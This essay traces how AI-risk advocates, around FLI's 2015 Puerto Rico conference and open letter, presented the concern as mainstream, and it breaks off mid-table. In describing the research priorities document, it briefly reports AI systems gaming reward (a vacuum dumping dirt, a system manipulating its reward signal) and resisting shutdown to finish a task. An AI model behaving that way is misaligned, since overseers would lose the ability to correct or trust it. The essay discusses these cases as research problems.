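# The strategy of presenting AI risk as a mainstream, uncontroversial concern

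## The problem the strategy was meant to solve

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, above all by pursuing goals that people did not intend and cannot correct. Until about 2014, few AI researchers would discuss it in public. Then some of the people who took it most seriously set out to make it respectable. They invited well-known AI researchers to conferences, circulated open letters that asked for little more than research, and mostly kept their own estimates of the chance of disaster private. This approach, called "mainstream framing" here, presented concern about AI risk as a moderate view that respected experts already shared. People in the field still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

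### The worry and its vocabulary

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scott Alexander quoted the passage in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He also quoted a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which used a less demanding definition and asked respondents to imagine machines that greatly surpass every human "in most professions".

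A machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. Tegmark (2015) argued in *Let's Get Prepared!* that people control tigers because they are smarter, not stronger, so they may lose control if they are no longer the smartest. He also compared the danger to building a hydroelectric dam, where the builders bear the local ants no ill will but the anthill is in the way. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which went on to organise the main conferences and several of the open letters.

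An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity couldn't learn from such a disaster and do better next time, so those who accept the argument that AI could cause one want work to start long before AI is capable of it. They call that work AI safety, but the term also covers any research or policy meant to keep present or future AI systems from causing serious harm. The mainstream framing relied on this breadth, which lets a researcher who wants self-driving cars to brake reliably and a researcher who fears extinction both sign a sentence in favour of AI safety.

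### Why the subject had no standing

In the *Timeline of AI safety* on the Timelines wiki, the idea that AI could threaten humanity hardly appears outside fiction before 1950. The 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" to English, depicted a robot revolt that wiped out humanity, and *The Terminator* (1984) featured Skynet, a military AI that tries to do the same.

The first organisations did little to make concern about AI risk respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a friendly, self-improving AI. It later turned to the danger of unfriendly AI and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky made much of the case in blog posts, from which the internet forum LessWrong grew. Until about 2012 the field also had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that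 hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, soberly described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. But a professor who cited that purpose in a grant application would have been citing an organisation with "Singularity" in its name. Alexander recalled that the usual response in 2007 was an invitation to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed this.

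In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They attributed the worry to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists. One subgroup proposed that researchers tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems. The panellists nevertheless thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Believers and sceptics could therefore have agreed to ask for this research six years before anyone built a campaign around that request.

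Ridicule and the risk of losing funding both gave researchers a professional reason to keep quiet about the danger from AI, even if they thought it was real. AI had been through "winters", periods when inflated hopes collapsed and funders left. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the prominent AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned colleagues in the 1980s how a winter unfolds: pessimism spreads among researchers and then to the press, funding is severely cut, and serious research ends. Three years after their warning, the AI industry began to shrink. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote in 2013 that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." Talk of machines taking over the world is a kind of hype, because it implies that very powerful machines may be near.

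### The warnings of 2014

By 2014, technical progress had begun to change researchers' views. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, written about five years after the AAAI panel, its co-chair Bart Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and felt alarmist. Since then, machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts, and a good fraction of the field had changed its mind about the pace of progress.

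The public warnings of that year still came mostly from outsiders. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such machines might arise and escape control. In May *The Independent* printed *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), an article by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that little serious research on the problem was being done outside four small non-profit institutes. Moss (2014), in a notice from Cambridge, described the article as a call for more research and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes.

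Later in the year Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark quoted in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016). Elon Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon. A *Slate* writer quoted by Alexander objected that talk of demons might hinder the sober collaboration between scientists and policymakers that Musk wanted.

Journalists used science fiction to write about AI risk. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* opened with a character from the video game *Halo*. Wei, a sympathetic blogger, shared a version of the Hawking article under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*. Tegmark complained that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". The complaint is fair, but the four authors had themselves opened the article with *Transcendence*,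 a Johnny Depp film about a mind that becomes a machine.

The publicity also showed that famous physicists could get the subject into the newspapers but could not vouch for it within computer science. Russell was the only one of the article's four authors who worked on AI. *Popular Science* responded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried, and other outlets quoted a few well-known sceptics to the same effect.

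### The five parts of the framing

The approach that developed in response had five parts. This list is reconstructed from articles, letters and meetings, not copied from a written plan.

1. Let AI researchers with credentials do the talking. Critics could wave away a cosmologist or a car manufacturer, but hardly the co-author of the field's standard textbook, which Russell was.
2. Ask only for research. This is a low-cost ask, a request that people can support without giving up much or believing that the risk is high. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can back it as easily as someone who puts it at one in two. Selman told colleagues that work on safeguards held "many interesting research opportunities", which is not how one usually announces a threat.
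3. List near-term and distant problems together. Hawking and his co-authors moved from autonomous weapons to lost jobs to machines beyond human control, within three paragraphs. A reader who cared about only one of these could still accept the list.
4. Leave out dates and risk estimates. A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. The *Independent* article has none. Authors were less strict about dates: Tegmark reported that most AI researchers at FLI's first conference, in January 2015, gave better than even odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes.
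5. Disown bans. Alexander agreed "whole-heartedly" with sceptics that only an idiot would demand a ban on AI research. Selman had a more practical objection. The field might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but automated driving and trading need much of the same underlying technology, and nobody could easily restrict that.

The strategy targeted the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without losing standing. In 2009, an AI professor could safely say "we should learn to verify what complex systems will do" but not "machines may escape our control." The strategy started with the acceptable claim and presented the other alongside it.

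### Private worry and public silence

The�strategy made most sense if researchers were already more worried than they let on, and there was some evidence that they were. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously", but he named nobody and had an interest in this being true. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by an attendee of a later FLI conference, recounts a speaker's story about a postdoctoral researcher who hid their AI safety research from their supervising professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

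Social scientists have two terms for this. Pluralistic ignorance is when people wrongly believe that most of their peers disagree with them, and so keep quiet. Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's views in public under social pressure. The two reinforce each other, because every person who conceals an opinion makes others who share it feel more alone. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this mechanism to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who carried them out. Citizens who hid their dislike of the regimes misled one another about how many they were, and opposition grew explosively once enough of them lost their fear.

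*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. If r(t) is the share of a group that has acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The share stops changing when F(r) = r.

Suppose ten AI researchers are privately worried, but the first will speak publicly only after one other person has, the second only after two others have, and so on up to the tenth. None of them will go first, so an observer who counts public statements finds no concern. If a senior figure from outside the group then speaks, the first researcher follows, which is enough for the second, and this continues until all ten have spoken. To the observer, the whole group seems to have become worried, though no one's private opinion has changed.

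The result is fragile. If researcher 3's threshold alone rises from three to four, the senior figure speaks and researchers 1 and 2 follow, but nobody else does, because everyone left is waiting for at least four people to speak. In Granovetter's own example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds from 0 to 99, and everyone ends up rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. In the researchers' case, if a second senior figure spoke at the same time as the first, four people would have spoken by researcher 3's turn, and all ten researchers would follow. If the model is roughly right, getting several eminent people to speak together does more than winning them over one by one.

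Speaking from a stage also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Someone who hears a speech in a full lecture hall, and hears the applause, knows what everyone else in the room has just heard. If ten researchers each received a confidential letter saying that most of their colleagues share the worry, each would know this but could not count on the others knowing it or acting on it.

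It is unclear how much such corrections achieve in practice. For *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots accept human-caused climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true figures had almost no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyles or their support for government action. It may have made believers more willing to voice their opinion, but the effect was tiny and its margin of error included zero. The comparison with AI risk is loose, because the participants were members of the public reading a statistic on a screen rather than scientists watching their own senior colleagues. Still, the results are a reason not to expect too much from announcing a consensus.

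The model can also produce a show of concern that most of the group doesn't share. Suppose the ten thresholds are the same, but only four of the researchers are worried. The other six have no strong view and go along because colleagues they respect have done so, or because it could bring them grants. All ten still follow when the senior figure speaks. The public record would look the same for both groups, and Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Alexander saw this at the Asilomar conference, which he thought created common knowledge of agreement "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

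False agreement can be self-enforcing. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) showed in laboratory experiments that people will press others to follow a norm they themselves privately reject, in order to look sincere. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulated a norm supported by a few fanatics and opposed by a large majority. The norm could not spread through a population in which everyone sees everyone else, but it could when people saw only their immediate neighbours. A conference lets researchers see more of their field, which ought to protect them from false agreement, but the organisers choose whom they see.

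Threshold models treat private opinions as fixed, but, as Selman describes, opinions were also changing because the technology was. A researcher who first spoke about AI risk in 2015 may have stopped being afraid to speak, become convinced of the risk, or followed others. We can't tell which from a signature.

### What would show that the framing was deliberate

Organisers' own statements, ideally from the time, are better evidence of a strategy than a plan inferred from a campaign's success. The best statements here are Tegmark's. Early in 2015 he was already contrasting a "sober research agenda" with the scaremongering that drowned it out. His book *Life 3.0* (2017), as quoted in a SuperSummary study guide, is more explicit: "Our goal was to shift the AI-safety conversation from worrying to working". He said this meant ending the bickering over how worried to be and agreeing on research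 projects that could start right away. That is close to an admission that the risk estimates were left out on purpose, though he published it two years after the event, when the approach looked like a success.

The design of a meeting is also evidence, because organisers decide whom to invite, whether reporters may attend and where superintelligence falls in the programme. Alexander, who attended the 2017 meeting, thought its organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence between safer topics so that prestigious guests could say they had come for the rest. Anyone can check the timetable, but his explanation for it is a guess, though a shrewd one.

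Drafting choices are harder to interpret. The *Independent* article gives no probability of catastrophe, and there are several possible explanations for the omission. Its authors may have feared that a number would frighten readers off, disagreed about the number, or thought that no honest number existed. Similarly, people who disowned bans may have been protecting their standing, or may simply have thought bans were a bad idea, as Selman's argument about drones suggests he did. A critic's later conviction that the authors must have been hiding something does not help to settle such questions, but an early draft with a figure struck out would, as would a letter between signatories about what to leave unsaid.

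## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of 2015

FLI put this approach into practice within a year of its founding. From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for its conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". On 11 January, FLI released an open letter that came out of the meeting.

The conference's official goal was to identify promising research, according to FLI's *2015 a year in review* (Conn, 2015). Tegmark gave a blunter account on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022. He recalled complaining that AI safety "really needed to be more mainstream", then making a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he wasn't working to change. He said he held the conference to "put some work into mainstreaming it". He dated the resolution to 1 January 2015, the day before the guests arrived, but that can't be right, because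 Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported at least six months of planning. The motive is still believable, though he described it seven years later.

### The meeting

Prominent AI researchers fronted the event. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, Horvitz and Selman from the sceptical AAAI panel, and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Tegmark was the only member who ran an organisation devoted to existential risk. The money, however, came from people and organisations worried about such risks: FLI itself, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped found both.

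FLI's caption to the group photograph lists 79 people. At least eighteen of them, almost a quarter, already worked on catastrophic risk; they worked for, or had founded, FLI, CSER, MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky and Soares came from MIRI. The company contingent included DeepMind's founders, Google's general counsel, both founders of the AI start-up Vicarious, and Musk. The university contingent included Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and senior figures in machine learning such as Tom Mitchell and Richard Sutton, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Agreement among these people was valuable, but because the organisers had picked the other guests, it did not show how widely the field shared their views.

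FLI invited no journalists and announced nothing until the meeting was over. It also applied a stricter version of the Chatham House rule. The usual rule lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, while FLI's version barred them from sharing anyone's statements without permission. A professor who was privately worried about machines escaping control could therefore say so to colleagues with much less risk that a newspaper or grant committee would hear of it. The secrecy also meant that the public first heard of the meeting at about the same time as it saw a letter signed by dozens of eminent people, so critics could not attack the guest list beforehand. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much the guests disagreed.

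The programme had five three-hour blocks. Saturday morning had one overview talk on each of the four themes, and Saturday afternoon had a session on jobs and the economy. Sunday morning's session covered whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. In the programme, the organisers expressly postponed discussion of what would happen afterwards, including whether machines would have goals, until four o'clock. The afternoon session was on the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk as speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. Monday morning covered law and ethics.

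This order gave economists and lawyers a reason to come that was unrelated to superintelligence. It also let AI researchers discuss feasibility, their own subject, before anyone asked them to discuss catastrophe. Because the title was a question, a sceptic could appear on stage without endorsing the premise. Both full days also included more than two hours of what the programme called "free play" and small-group discussion on the beach, where people could presumably learn one another's views.

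By the participants' accounts, the conference worked. Soares, who was leading MIRI by the summer, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that he had arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on a response. Tegmark recalled that when someone mentioned the claim that people worried about AI don't understand computers, the AI researchers there "laughed hard", which made it common knowledge among them that they rejected the claim.

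But Soares had expected a dispute about whether superintelligence is dangerous, and the agreement he reported was that there are challenges. Someone who thought superintelligence a fantasy could agree with that. He was also writing just before a MIRI fundraiser, when signs of momentum were welcome. One of his signs that the field was "taking notice" was AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who was organising a debate at the same AAAI conference, wrote in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that the workshop was due later that January, which is too soon for the Puerto Rico meeting to have caused it.

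### What the letter contains

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It opens with a short history of AI that ends with recent successes such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. The second paragraph describes how small improvements had become worth large sums, which attracted more investment. It then raises the prospect of ending disease and poverty, and only then mentions "avoiding potential pitfalls". In the third paragraph the signers recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and in the last they call such research important, timely and possible to start now.

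The open letter makes very modest requests. It names no sum of money, funder or deadline, and it does not call for anyone to stop doing anything. It uses the phrase "broad consensus" only for the statement that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more, which few people in the field would have disputed.

The letter's wording is just as careful. Its four paragraphs use "benefit" or "beneficial" six times and "pitfalls" once. They never use "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction", and "control" appears only in "control theory", an engineering discipline. The letter also does not mention that most AI researchers at the conference thought human-level AI was more likely than not within their lifetimes.

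Eight months earlier, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had written very differently about AI in *The Independent*. They imagined it developing weapons "we cannot even understand" and wrote that its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes the article and notes that all four also signed the letter. It is unlikely that all four had become less worried since May, but the letter needed signatures from people who would never have signed the article.

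The letter's clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" comes close to the original worry. Yudkowsky or Bostrom would read it as the whole problem of superintelligence, while an engineer at a car company would read it as a description of a working product. Both could sign it without being deceived, as long as nobody later treated their signatures as agreement about which problem they had in mind.

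Even signers read more into the letter than it contains. In *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, Cecilia Tilli (2015) of the Future of Humanity Institute, who attended the conference, summarised the letter as making three claims. One was that AI, for all its potential to help, can also be "extremely damaging", which is stronger than anything in the text.

### Superintelligence in the attached document

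The letter came with a longer document on research priorities, and anyone who wanted to know what the organisers were worried about had to read that. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, wrote about eight pages before the references. Research on long-term problems takes up roughly 40% of this text. The passage that deals directly with superintelligence and an intelligence explosion takes up about 6%, on the last page before the references. (The version described here has the date 23 January, so the earliest signers may have seen a slightly different one.)

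The short-term part begins with jobs, the law of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Then come four areas of computer science, three of them with a question attached:

- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

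The long-term part uses the same four headings, so a reader moves from household robots to machines that resist shutdown without any obvious change of subject. Under validity, the short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again, because its designers rewarded dirt collected when they wanted a clean floor. The long-term example of the same mistake is a very capable system that manipulates its own reward signal. Under control, the short-term problem is how an automated car hands the wheel back to its driver. The long-term problem is that a system choosing the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once off. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for work on "corrigible" systems, which would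 not resist correction or shutdown. It also discusses systems that gather resources because resources help with almost any goal, and "containers" for AI that might behave badly outside them.

So the 6% figure understates how much of the document concerns loss of control, which the long-term part discusses throughout under technical names. The document keeps its open discussion of superintelligence short, and that discussion consists largely of two quotations from other sources. The first, from the AAAI panel's report, includes the panel's scepticism. The second, from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of AI, contains the most alarming words in the document, about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". The word "extinction" does not appear in the main text.

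"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified long-term research by comparing it with home insurance. People insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire, and a modest investment in research likewise needs only a "non-negligible" probability to be justified. The paper also warned against overconfidence by citing two failed predictions: Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

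The probability in this argument is not the probability of a disaster, however. It is the chance that researchers *succeed* in building AI with human-like breadth. To get from there to insurance takes two more numbers. Let p be the chance of success, q the chance that success leads to catastrophe if nobody does the research, and r the share of that danger the research removes. If the catastrophe would cost L and the research costs C, the research is worth paying for when

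p × q × r × L > C.

Suppose someone sets p at 10% and q and r at 1% each. The product is one in 100,000, so if the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, spending up to $10 million makes sense. For human extinction, L would be far larger and the case stronger. A sceptic and a pessimist may disagree about q by a factor of fifty and both support the spending. But readers were never asked to agree on q or r, which are the numbers that matter once a measure is expensive. Someone who accepts a $10 million research programme on these figures has no reason to accept a policy costing a thousand times as much.

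### The headlines

Despite the letter's mild wording, much of the press coverage was alarming. Tegmark complained that within a day reporters had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of a robot uprising. CNET's report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a sociopathic supercomputer and described a pledge to keep AI within human control, although the letter contains no pledge. A calmer news report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), still used the words "safety" and "dangers" to explain the letter, which contains neither word.

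*Popular Science* accused other journalists of lying, and called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. Superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Then Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. *Popular Science* added an update conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

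The reporters had exaggerated the text, but they were right about the organisers, who were open about their purpose. University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice about two professors who had signed, described FLI as an organisation "seeking to lessen existential risks". Hawking and Musk, the two best-known signers, had both spent the previous year warning about AI. FLI had mixed feelings about the coverage, but it proudly listed the outlets that had featured the letter, including CNET, in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

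Moderation also did not protect the authors from critics who thought any such concern was hostile to technology. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was calling them Luddites. Russell and Tegmark replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that managing the effects of powerful technology was "common sense". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark added a passage to the journal version of the priorities document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which they "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI".

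### What a signature meant

The letter had just over 70 signatures on the day of its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). It had more than 6,000 by March and eventually more than 8,000, and the counter on FLI's website later stood at 11,251. These totals are weak evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor noted that the signers included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals.

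The names at the top of the list gave the letter its credibility. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, three pioneers of the neural-network methods behind the recent progress, were among the first thirteen, although FLI's caption places none of them in Puerto Rico. Musk was 37th, Hawking 46th and Yudkowsky 48th. Somebody probably sorted the names, since AI researchers come first, then entrepreneurs, then professors from other fields, although the magazine said it had kept the order in which people signed.

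GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists hadn't engaged with the arguments about AI risk. It put most of that work on hold when it heard about the conference, which its staff attended. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August, GiveWell acknowledged that it didn't know whether the letter's signers meant to support research on loss of control, one item among many in the attached document. It argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did mean to support it, experts thought the problem worth studying, which was a reason to take it more seriously. If they didn't, they had probably not engaged with the question, since they had signed without public comment or disclaimer, as far as GiveWell had seen. The people best placed to examine a possible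 catastrophe might then be failing to do so, which was a reason to invest in preparation.

Several signers who explained their views sincerely supported research but expressed little alarm. Selman thought "a few people" should look into the possibility of runaway AI, and that they would first have to define the problem. Walsh, who disclosed in The Conversation that he was an early signer, thought that AI capable of threatening society was probably 30 or 40 years away, and that climate change was more pressing. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, also signed. In 2016 he declared in the title of an article that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* was a reply to it. GiveWell's inference holds in a weak form, since Selman, at least, agreed that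 somebody should look into the matter, which is more than most of the field had said publicly in 2009.

A signature can't establish much more than that, because the letter was so easy to sign. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers are seriously worried about loss of control, and that FLI could have sent them either a mild letter or a blunt one that mentioned catastrophe. The figures below are invented, but they show the trade:

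| Letter | Worried researchers who sign | Unworried researchers who sign | All researchers who sign | Signers who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 80% | 83% | 23% |
| Blunt | 50% | 5% | 14% | 71% |

The mild letter gets six times as many signatures, but a signature raises the chance that the signer is worried only from 20% to 23%. GiveWell would have learned far more about what AI researchers believed from the blunt letter, but that letter would have impressed the newspapers, and perhaps the funders, far less. FLI was trying to make the subject respectable, so the mild letter was the better choice for its purpose.

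GiveWell's treatment of signers who didn't mean it is less convincing. Silence about one item on a long list is weak evidence that a signer hadn't thought about it. The letter describes the attached document as giving "many examples" of useful research, so signing the letter did not commit anyone to every example. A researcher could have studied the arguments about superintelligence, found them unconvincing, and signed to support the work on verification. Two signers, Selman and Walsh, had also commented publicly in January, seven months before GiveWell published, and the reasons they gave show that they had thought about the question.

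The argument is also suspicious because it treats both sincere and careless signatures as reasons to raise one's estimate of the risk. That is coherent only if some other response would have lowered the estimate, such as experts refusing to sign, or signing but carefully explaining why loss of control was not worth preparing for. GiveWell's two cases leave out this informed dissent.

The argument is stronger as advice about where to spend money. If nobody has inspected a building's wiring, that is not evidence that the wiring is faulty, but it is a good reason to pay for an inspection. Similarly, neglect by experts can make further research more valuable without making catastrophe more probable. GiveWell may have meant little more than this, since it wrote of "investing in preparation".

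GiveWell had looked for informed dissent, and its case depends more on that search than on the letter's signatures. It approached senior computer scientists, looked for counterarguments at the conference, and read the published replies to Bostrom's book. It found the objections "largely unconvincing", partly because many critics attacked the idea of machines with hostile emotions, when the argument was about machines faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal. The people who helped it judge were not neutral. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its two main advisers on the subject, had attended the conference and signed the letter. Luke Muehlhauser, whose collection of replies to critics GiveWell recommended, had run MIRI before joining GiveWell's staff. GiveWell disclosed Muehlhauser's history and invited readers to examine the critics' arguments for themselves.

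## The claim that AI researchers already agreed

Four months after the 2015 letter, in May, the blogger Scott Alexander published "AI Researchers on AI Risk" on Slate Star Codex. The essay used AI researchers' own statements about superintelligence as evidence, whereas a signature on the letter revealed little about what its signer believed. Alexander listed prominent researchers who took the subject seriously, then argued that the sceptics wanted much the same things anyway.

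### Alexander's list

Alexander complained that journalists who dismissed the celebrities' warnings all quoted the same few sceptics, such as LeCun and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, and never mentioned researchers who disagreed. For his own list he accepted only full professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. They had to work on AI themselves, and they had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is, roughly, Good's intelligence explosion.)

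He listed twelve people, two of whom, Turing and Good, were dead. The others included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and practical dangers some time after it. Sutton had told the Puerto Rico conference that the machines "will not be under our control".

The "and/or" wording allowed Alexander to include people who were not especially alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and, according to the blurb Alexander quoted, embraced them as our evolutionary heirs. Jürgen Schmidhuber said Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", then sketched a design that might keep a self-improving machine on the right path. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, took the singularity very seriously but declined to say much about what it would mean. Alexander's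 only evidence for including Murray Shanahan was a bookseller's description of a book that was three months from publication.

Alexander refuted the claim that no real AI researcher was worried by naming several who were, though one would have been enough. But a list of names can't show how common the worry was. Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that quotations can establish that a view is no longer fringe, but they don't reveal the distribution of opinion unless one also knows how many big names there are and whose remarks reach print. Nobody knows how many equally eminent professors Alexander left out because they had said nothing.

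In the comments, a reader called Harald K suggested that AI researchers are biased because people who are optimistic about superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that he would accept this from anyone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since accepting both objections would leave nobody to trust. That is a good reply to a critic who uses whichever objection suits him, but it doesn't remove the bias. As another reader answered, both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons.

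Alexander ended by thanking "some people from MIRI and FLI" for help and suggestions, without saying what they had suggested. Anyone could verify the quotations, but both organisations needed the subject to become respectable, so the essay was not an independent check on the letter that FLI had released in January.

### Believers and sceptics

Alexander worried that his list would suggest a field split into two camps, which he thought was wrong. He wrote that sceptics and believers both wanted a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary parts of the problem, without panic or bans, and his summaries of the two sides differed mainly in the order of those points. He also saw little disagreement about when human-level AI would arrive. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then stepping down as head of MIRI, both expected it later than the typical researcher in Bostrom's survey.

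Alexander counted even the sceptics' statements as support, commenting, "With enemies like these, who needs friends?" His best example was LeCun, who was probably the most vocal sceptic of all. Asked to clarify his position, LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and set guidelines. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel, told American public radio that he doubted existing programs could grow into something that takes over the world, but that even a small chance made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

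LeCun and Horvitz, however, were asking for somewhat different work. LeCun's model was the bioethics panels that biologists had in the 1970s and 1980s, before genetic engineering was in wide use, and he added that there was "quite a bit of time". Such a panel could meet for years without addressing the technical problem MIRI worked on. Horvitz came closer to that problem, since he and his colleagues had been asking how to build an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself.

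Alexander conceded one large disagreement, about "how quickly we need to act". He traced it to the idea of a hard takeoff, in which AI improves so fast that people lose control before they can respond. Researchers can reasonably wait until the problem appears if progress will be gradual, but they need a solution beforehand if a hard takeoff is possible. He also admitted seeing less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood this possibility, or any of the technical work on it.

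That admission weakens his case more than he let on. People who haven't understood an argument can't be said to agree with it, even if they agree that somebody should look into it. The question of urgency also mattered, since it determined whether "a couple of bright people" was a sensible precaution or far too little.

### What a cheap request reveals

As in the insurance argument of January 2015, people who disagree about the danger can still support cheap research. Suppose that a more expensive measure is proposed alongside it, and that 1,000,000 units are at stake. Research costs 10 units and cuts the risk by 1% of its size, so a risk of 50% falls to 49.5%. A pause in AI development costs 5,000 units and cuts the risk by 10% of its size, so 50% falls to 45%. The expected gain from each measure is again the risk, times the share of it removed, times the stakes.

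| Risk estimate | Gain from research (cost 10) | Gain from a pause (cost 5,000) | What this person supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | Research only |
| 5% | 500 | 5,000 | Research, and indifferent about a pause |
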